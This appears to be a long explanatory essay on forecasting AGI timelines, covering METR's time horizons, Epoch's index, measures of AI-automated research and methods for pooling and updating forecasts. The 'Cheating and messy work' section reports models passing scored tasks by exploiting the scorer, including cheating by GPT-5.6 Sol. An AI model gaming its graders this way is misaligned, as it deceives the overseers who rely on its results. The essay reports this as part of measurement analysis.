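*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's lines to the same two targets and gives a margin of error for each date, based on 10,000 random resamplings of the models. The paper warns that these margins leave out errors in METR's choice of tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2025, when their central date for the work-month was mid-2029. Most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from not knowing whether the results apply to real work.

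They chose the work-month because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task could found companies, write large applications and make scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant tasks of every kind, and METR's are nearly all software and research engineering, so the dates in the table are not dates for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point soon after the original study and added that the results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That second claim made sense when the horizon seemed to double every seven months, but it is much weaker now.

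### Too few long tasks

METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. David Rein of METR warned readers that the group means it literally when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

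The margin greatly affects the dates. With a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who starts from 5 hours gets a work-month horizon in October 2027, while one who starts from 66 hours gets July 2026, which has already passed.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If five people each spent a month on each of 20 tasks, METR would need more than eight years of skilled labor. For its newest and longest tasks, METR has estimated how long people would take. If every estimate were twice the true time, the measured horizon would double, which would shift the forecast dates by only one doubling time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would make the trend look steeper or flatter than it is.

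In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's own data give this criticism some support. Kwa and colleagues timed people on real changes to METR's software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. At those ratios, a 40-hour task might take someone who knows the code only two to eight hours.

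*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's public data on 228 tasks. Overall, the time people take on a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

### Cheating and messy work

A model can also sometimes pass an automatically scored task by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in four attempts out of ten, cheats to pass in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if METR counts cheating as success, 40% if METR counts it as failure and 57% if METR discards those attempts. The task therefore falls inside the 50% horizon unless METR counts cheating as failure. METR had to deal with cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider the resulting figures robust.

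Automatic scoring also limits METR to tidy tasks, while in most jobs people have to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and avoid mistakes they can't undo. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, but if the same pattern holds for ordinary jobs, AI will reach a given horizon on messy work a fairly constant time after it does on tidy work.

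METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other new tests support the same conclusion. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long assignments in eleven professional and technical fields. In one finance task, the model must search about 2,000 files on a private equity deal, much as a junior associate would. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some scores in other fields, so these results partly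 measure what companies allow their models to do.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses much the same curve as METR's horizon, but estimates difficulty from the models' results instead of from how long tasks take humans. A benchmark that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty, and a model that does well on it gets a high score. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

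On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The units are arbitrary and no score corresponds to AGI, so researchers can't forecast a date for AGI from the index alone. They can use it to see whether progress is speeding up. Epoch finds that the pace of progress increased in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

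Naam describes a rule of thumb in which a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend but does not independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers.

### Attempts to measure generality

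A model that scores high on coding or mathematics could still have large gaps elsewhere. To look for such gaps, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed. The abilities came from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and each was worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 just under 60. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100 around the start of 2029.

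That date isn't a reliable forecast, because both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories and the line is right only if that changes. Giving every ability 10 points also hides how much a single gap can matter. A model could score 90 and still be useless for many jobs because it forgets by Friday what it learned on Monday.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns in unfamiliar situations. The player gets a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, while the best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. On one day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

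The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, and it still represents a very large rise in six months. The higher score suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a good way to track what it had already tried, though it doesn't show how well the same setup would work outside these games. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and neither score measures whether the model can do a job.

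Less formal tests also show uneven abilities. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks, and calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From a single request, the model worked out how to control an undocumented USB keyboard and wrote six games for it, but the blogger still found it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

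### How much AI research AI systems do

Generality matters less if, as Cotra came to think, AI only has to automate AI research. Companies have begun to measure how close they are to this. Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings, estimates that its Claude models "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the share can't keep growing at this rate because it can't exceed 100%, so the date depends on how the forecaster expects the growth to level off.

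OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need (OpenAI's estimate) | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. If we place each range at its geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths in the table, but the difference makes sense because the agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

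Naam's more careful estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that projections from Epoch's index are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Some of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, adjusting for METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. At 50% success the two sources nearly match, since a task that takes a contractor 40 hours may take an insider two to eight.

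The remaining disagreement about growth rates affects the forecast more than the 33-fold gap does. That gap is about five doublings, which would delay a milestone by 20 months if each doubling took four months. If OpenAI's 80% horizon kept growing at the slow rate in the rough calculation, it would not reach a work-month until about 2040. At the growth rate of the 50% horizon, OpenAI's agents would get there in 2029. Seven months of data are too few to show which rate is the better guide, and research that people can check and correct may not require 80% success.

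OpenAI's agents are also much better at some research jobs than others. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that serves models to users. The company's staff still clearly find them valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

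### Is AI research speeding up?

METR investigated Anthropic to try to measure directly how much faster the whole company was progressing, which an agent's success rate doesn't show. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

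The result matters partly because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the new report suggested that it had.

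AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments. Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, admits that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of three unreleased models are included.

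Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them work faster and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. Another METR experiment shows that such contributions can be small. It used the *NanoGPT speedrun*, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

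METR calls the budget at which people and AI achieve equal gains the *expenditure horizon*. The best model's expenditure horizon was about $3,300, so AI was cheaper than people for small improvements but worse value for large ones. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy gains. The models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the trends will hold

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to the time horizon itself, because it rates a task's difficulty for AI by how long people take. That assumption fits some tasks badly, such as certain spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance but models fail, and some long jobs that models can finish in seconds. In METR's data, human time predicts AI success well across software tasks, which partly answers the objection, but those data can't establish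 that the same is true of law or management.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, says large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs a working model of the physical world, which it can't get from text alone. AI systems' ability to complete longer software tasks is weak evidence against this view, since none of METR's tasks require such a model.

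People who expect the trends to hold have been better at predicting test results so far. Cotra made forecasts on 14 January 2026 and a month later considered the ones about software much too conservative, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its score. That spending can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026.

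Reinforcement learning also explains why both sides can point to good evidence. It works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, which are the areas that METR's horizon and most benchmarks cover. Companies can't easily use it to teach a model which research direction to choose, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was right. Optimists expect skills from checkable tasks to carry over to judgment, or expect companies to find ways to score it, while skeptics expect judgment to keep lagging behind. METR's new judgment tasks test this more directly than its original chart, but they are too recent to show a trend.

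## How are the lines combined into one forecast?

A forecaster who uses several lines of evidence ends up with several probabilities for the same event. A projection of computing power may suggest that AGI by 2040 is as likely as not, while the long record of failed attempts suggests that it is improbable. If she has to plan around the date, she needs to combine these probabilities. She can *pool* the forecasts by taking some kind of average, or start from one forecast and *update* it with the rest of the evidence. The two methods can give very different answers from the same evidence.

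### Pooling

Suppose her three methods give an 8%, 25% and 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and she gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 because she trusts the last one most. The simplest rule, *linear pooling*, is a weighted average:

0.2 × 8% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.5 × 50% = 34%

The main alternative averages the *odds*, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Her three forecasts have odds of 0.087, 0.333 and 1. For the *weighted geometric mean of odds*, she raises each to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

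0.087^0.2 × 0.333^0.3 × 1^0.5 = 0.44

Odds of 0.44 to 1 are a probability of 0.44/1.44, or 31%.

Here the two rules differ by only three points, but the gap grows quickly if one forecast is extreme.

| Lowest forecast (the others stay at 25% and 50%) | Weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 31% |
| 1% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 15% |
| 0% | 33% | 0% |

If one method's forecast is zero, the geometric mean is also zero regardless of the other forecasts, while a weighted average loses only that method's contribution.

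Epoch AI's 2023 review of timelines used the weighted average for models and the geometric mean for people's judgments. Each model starts from its own assumptions. If one set of assumptions is right and nobody knows which, the chance of AGI is the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its model is right. Because the weights add up to 100%, this method assumes that one of the models is right. Cotra avoided that assumption in her own model by reserving 10% for the possibility that all her anchors were too low.

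People's forecasts differ from those of models because each person has usually considered several models already. Epoch combined people's forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which it calls forecasting best practice. One argument for this method is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a finding triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the three forecasts comes out at 57% either way. The weighted average gives 61% if the forecaster pools first and 57% if she pools afterwards. She can remove the mismatch by also giving more weight to the forecasts under which the finding was more likely. This makes sense for rival models but is harder to justify for people who have all weighed much the same arguments.

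Both rules need forecasts of the same event. Epoch warned that its sources defined transformative AI and AGI in slightly different ways, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

### Updating and double counting

A forecaster using Bayesian updating takes her prior odds from one line of evidence and multiplies them by the Bayes factor of each new finding. Suppose the outside view gives a 10% chance of AGI by some date, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns two things, each three times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, so each has a Bayes factor of 3. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to 3 to 9 and then 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

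If the second finding only repeats the first, she has learned one thing and the odds should stop at 3 to 9, or 25%. Counting it again would double her forecast without any new evidence. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. The correct calculation is

new odds = old odds × factor for the first finding × factor for the second, given the first

If the second finding is only 1.5 times as likely in the early case once the forecaster knows the first, the odds become 4.5 to 9, or a 33% chance. A rise in METR's time horizon followed by a rise in Epoch's index should count as less than two findings, because the measures overlap. A survey taken after METR published its chart overlaps with the chart too, since many respondents had probably seen it. Counting evidence twice can also make a forecast too late. Davidson's prior already includes the decades without AGI, so a forecaster who starts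 from it and then lowers her odds because "people have been failing since 1956" has counted those failures twice.

Pooling has the opposite weakness. It is too cautious when each person knows something the others don't, because a pooled forecast always falls between the lowest and highest of its inputs. If two people both start at 10%, and each learns of a different, independent finding that triples the odds, each will move to 25%. Any average of their forecasts is also 25%, but someone who knew both findings would say 50%. Pooling is reasonable when everyone has the same information.

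A forecaster therefore has to know what went into each forecast to choose between the methods, and this is rarely easy to find out from published forecasts.

### Karnofsky's synthesis

In 2021, Karnofsky combined the lines of evidence by judgment and gave no weights. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
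|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's estimate from past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

He used Davidson's work to help decide how skeptical to be at the start. Having concluded that an early date needed no extraordinary proof, he mostly accepted the direct estimates rather than averaging the three sources. An equal average would give 57% by 2100, ten points below his figure of two-thirds. A weighted average that counted the survey and the biological anchors equally would match his figure only if Davidson's estimate had a weight of about 15%.

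This avoids treating a deliberately uninformed prior as a rival to a detailed model, but it makes the result hard to check, because readers can't see how much the forecast would change if they distrusted the survey. Karnofsky himself saw signs that the surveyed researchers weren't thinking very hard about the question. He compared relying on them alone to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know about part of the problem but don't specialize in forecasting.

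He expected many readers to say they would wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticized one another's work and reached a consensus, as in climate science. He had some sympathy with this and agreed that the group discussing the subject was small and insular. But no academic field studies the question, and he thought transformative AI might arrive before one matured. Open Philanthropy had also paid outside economists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers to review much of the work. Some of them disagreed on significant points, but he found no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus.

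### Epoch's weighted review

Epoch AI published the weights it gave to five models and five judgment-based forecasts. Eight staff members rated how likely each model was to be essentially right and how well calibrated each judgment-based forecast was likely to be. Epoch used the average ratings as the weights.

| Forecast | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
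| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Past effort (Davidson) | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Economic phase changes | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Count of insights | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| **Judgments** | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
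| Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 0.08 | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Geometric mean of odds | | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The model of economic phase changes builds on Hanson's work and estimates how many times the world economy will double before its next big jump in growth. The count of insights starts from a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes that the rest will come at a steady rate. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It requires hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, so the model's date is when the last of these is ready. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records, eight of whom contributed.

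The combined median is 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. The models' date is later partly because almost half their weight is on methods that give advanced AI about a one-in-five chance or less of arriving by 2100. Epoch thought most of those making the judgments relied on recent progress and trends in research rather than on comparisons with other technologies or periods.

The models' combined forecast depends heavily on the weights. One staff member put 83% of the weight on biological anchors, which gives a 41% chance by 2050 using the figures in the table. Another put 14% on them, which gives 16%. The pooling rule also matters. A geometric mean of the models' odds gives about 24% by 2050, compared with 29% for a weighted average. (Epoch's published 27% is slightly lower than that average, probably because it fitted a smooth curve to each model first.) For the judgments, both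 rules give 57%, because the people and groups mostly gave similar answers.

Curve-fitting can also distort a forecast. Epoch fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 but ignored his figure for 2036. The curve gave a 24% chance by 2030, although Karnofsky had claimed only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch warned that the curve would miss important parts of his beliefs.

Averaging 2089 and 2045 would count some evidence twice. Cotra's model is one of the models, and she also used it for her own forecast. Karnofsky's forecast relies partly on her model and partly on Davidson's. Epoch kept the models and the judgments separate because it saw the models as what people use to form a prior and the judgments as what they believe after considering everything. Most of the inputs date from 2022 or earlier, so the review is now more useful for its method than for its forecasts.

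### The AI Futures Model

A forecaster can also build several kinds of evidence into one model, so that each supplies a different input. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project combined METR's time-horizon benchmark with a model of what drives AI progress. It decided against deferring to experts because they disagreed too much. It also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, but nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to AGI. The team thought that forecasts based on the brain's computing power had done surprisingly well, but that benchmarks now gave better evidence of how much computation AGI needs.

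The forecast has three stages. For the automated coder, the user extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses what horizon such a system would need. The model converts that horizon into effective compute and estimates when a leading company will have it. Slower growth in chips and staff would delay the date, while AI that helps with research would bring it forward. The model can also make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. The team prefers this version because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually curve upward.

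The next stage covers *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers unnecessary. The stage can be short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, or long if experiments have to wait for chips.

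In the last stage AI improves itself, and its pace depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months in total when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and about 45 months when each takes 1.2 times as long. With Lifland's median inputs, and counting only improvements in taste, this factor was 1.2, but it was below 1 in 38% of his simulations.

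The model draws a value for each uncertain input from a range chosen by the forecaster, calculates a future from those values, and repeats the process many times. The milestone dates across all the simulations make up the distribution. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the team describes the others as intuitive guesses.

The design of the model matters as much as the inputs. The team's previous model, built for *AI 2027*, put full coding automation three to five years earlier than the new one does. Where the gap was five years, new input estimates explained only about one year of it. About two years came from assuming that early AI systems speed up research less, partly because the old model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, as did counting the chips that experiments need. The team said these improvements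 to the model had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

The assumed shape of METR's trend had a similar effect. When Kokotajlo replaced the curved trend with a straight one and kept his other inputs, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. A straight trend with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

### Adjusting the model by hand

The forecasters then used their judgment to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He had similarly chosen 2030 when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, and by late 2025 he thought his own date looked better than the model's.

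Kokotajlo's intuition was that the automated coder was less than five years away. He suspected this intuition was wrong and kept the model's median, but widened the distribution in both directions. The wider distribution gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model but forecast different dates for the automated coder. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the model's authors guessed that the biggest cause outside the model's explicit inputs was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that coding agents would reach that level in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt they would take longer. A model lets readers inspect most of a forecast, but its users may still disagree because of hunches it doesn't include.

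Correcting a model by intuition can also double-count evidence. A forecaster who has followed METR's chart for a year will have intuitions shaped by it, so if she uses them to correct a model that already includes the chart, she counts some of the same evidence twice. But a correction for factors the model leaves out, such as Lifland's adjustment for training data, adds new information.

### Adding coding uplift and revenue

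By April 2026, both median arrival dates for the automated coder had moved earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, because nobody could say what time horizon it corresponded to.

They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extended the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Small changes to these inputs change the result a lot.

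| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of only 1.04 | April 2030 |

A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. But the earlier figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that the growth rate is still informative unless this bias has been increasing.

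A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection, that even a huge speed-up doesn't show AI could work without people. If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and humans did the rest, the work would go 20 times as fast, yet a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model addresses this partly by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and partly by calculating the uplift at that point instead of fixing it in advance.

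The revenue method links a company's annual revenue to its score on Epoch's index. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points, or roughly a year of progress. The team expected this growth to slow and assumed revenue would multiply by five to seven each year. The user then has to guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an automated coder. Revenue is only loosely linked to ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

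The team ran the model once with each of the three methods and combined the resulting distributions in a weighted mixture (linear pooling). They gave coding uplift the most weight.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He noted that slowing the *AI 2027* scenario to match real progress also gave similar dates. He had guessed his inputs without first calculating what they implied. But the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors admit in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs. The three methods also share the rest of the model, so an error in its forecast of computing power would move all their dates in the same direction.

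Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered the chance it gave him of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### The November update

Less than three months later, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

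| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the change since December is larger than the difference between the dates. If the new forecast is right, Lifland's earlier adjustments for unknown mistakes went in the wrong direction.

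The team used several simple methods alongside the full model. Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much faster they work gave mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several start from Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they would mostly be wrong together if progress at Anthropic is slower than it looks.

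For the full model, the team kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

Filtering simulations in this way is a form of updating, and it works well if the model is right. But a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model, and thinks the speed-up had a 4% chance if the model is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Her odds on the model fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, so she should now be only 44% sure of it. She should also trust the February 2027 date less, because it comes from the fastest few simulations of a model that has just failed a test. The team looked for the cause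 of the failure but reached no strong conclusion, and its own forecast for 2027 isn't based only on the filtered model.

How much anyone else should change their forecast depends on which evidence they had already counted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks why people needed METR to persuade them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. He had believed the companies, so he changed his forecast only slightly, to a little under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who had dismissed the companies' statements as marketing had more reason to change their forecast, because METR had looked for itself. Still, Anthropic's redactions limit how much the report should count. Mother Jones quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and says that Cotra, who works at METR, also wants much more concrete evidence.

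The team could change the model's inputs again. For example, Naam cites OpenAI results as evidence against METR's chart. If the team added those results to its mixture as another method, the combined date would probably move later, by an amount that depends on the weight they were given.

### Keeping the distribution wide

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against settling on either a short or a long timeline. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and each may know something the others don't. A forecaster who is confident of a narrow range of years has to assume that her judgment is better than that of nearly everyone who disagrees with her. Ord also points out that most of these people have wide distributions themselves. He thinks a mixture of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

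Reducing such a mixture to one number can be misleading. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2032, and another gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2060. Each puts 10% before their range and 10% after it. The median of an equally weighted mixture of their forecasts falls between 2032 and 2040, a period in which both experts consider arrival unlikely.

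Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. The distribution gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Different arrival dates call for different plans. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same companies, technologies and American president will probably still be in place. By 2035, a financial crash might have wiped out today's leading companies, China might have caught up in chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. Work that depends on the details of today's politics is therefore less useful if AI arrives late, while training researchers or founding a new field is more useful.

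Planners need to know the chance that a project will take effect before transformative AI arrives, which a median arrival date doesn't give them. Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quicker project were worth 60% of the book's full value but were certain to finish in time, the book would still be the better choice unless the chance of AI within five years exceeded 40%. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now than later because few people are doing it yet, which favors the quicker project.

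He wants governments and universities to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. A group can prepare for several possible arrival dates at once by dividing them among its members, which one person usually can't do.

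Ord argues that a wide distribution doesn't justify picking whichever date one likes or waiting until the uncertainty goes away. A mayor whose town has a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption next year can't ignore that risk just because the 80% chance of no eruption is also credible. And by the time everyone is certain about AI, it will be too late for most responses.

Even a wide distribution should change in response to new evidence. Ord published his one-in-five figure before METR's November report. Suppose someone who shared it thought the report was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives within five years as if it doesn't. Her odds would rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a 43% chance. That is just high enough to make the quicker project the better choice, though her forecast would still include later arrival dates spanning decades. Mowshowitz, who expects AI much sooner than Ord does, gives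 similar advice about planning. He thinks a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

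## Why is no line ranked as the strongest?

A forecaster who keeps her distribution wide still has to decide how much weight to give each line of evidence. Maas lists the lines "with no specific ranking" by strength, and he gives no reason in his notes. He may have left them unranked only because he set out to organize and list sources rather than examine each topic in detail. Several other possible reasons, some better than others, appear in the wider debate over AI forecasts.

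### Different targets

The lines of evidence don't all forecast the same event. MacAskill asks which century will matter most, Roodman's curve gives a date for explosive growth, AI Impacts asks about machines that can do every task, and METR measures how well models do on software tasks. Which line is the best guide therefore depends on what one wants to forecast.

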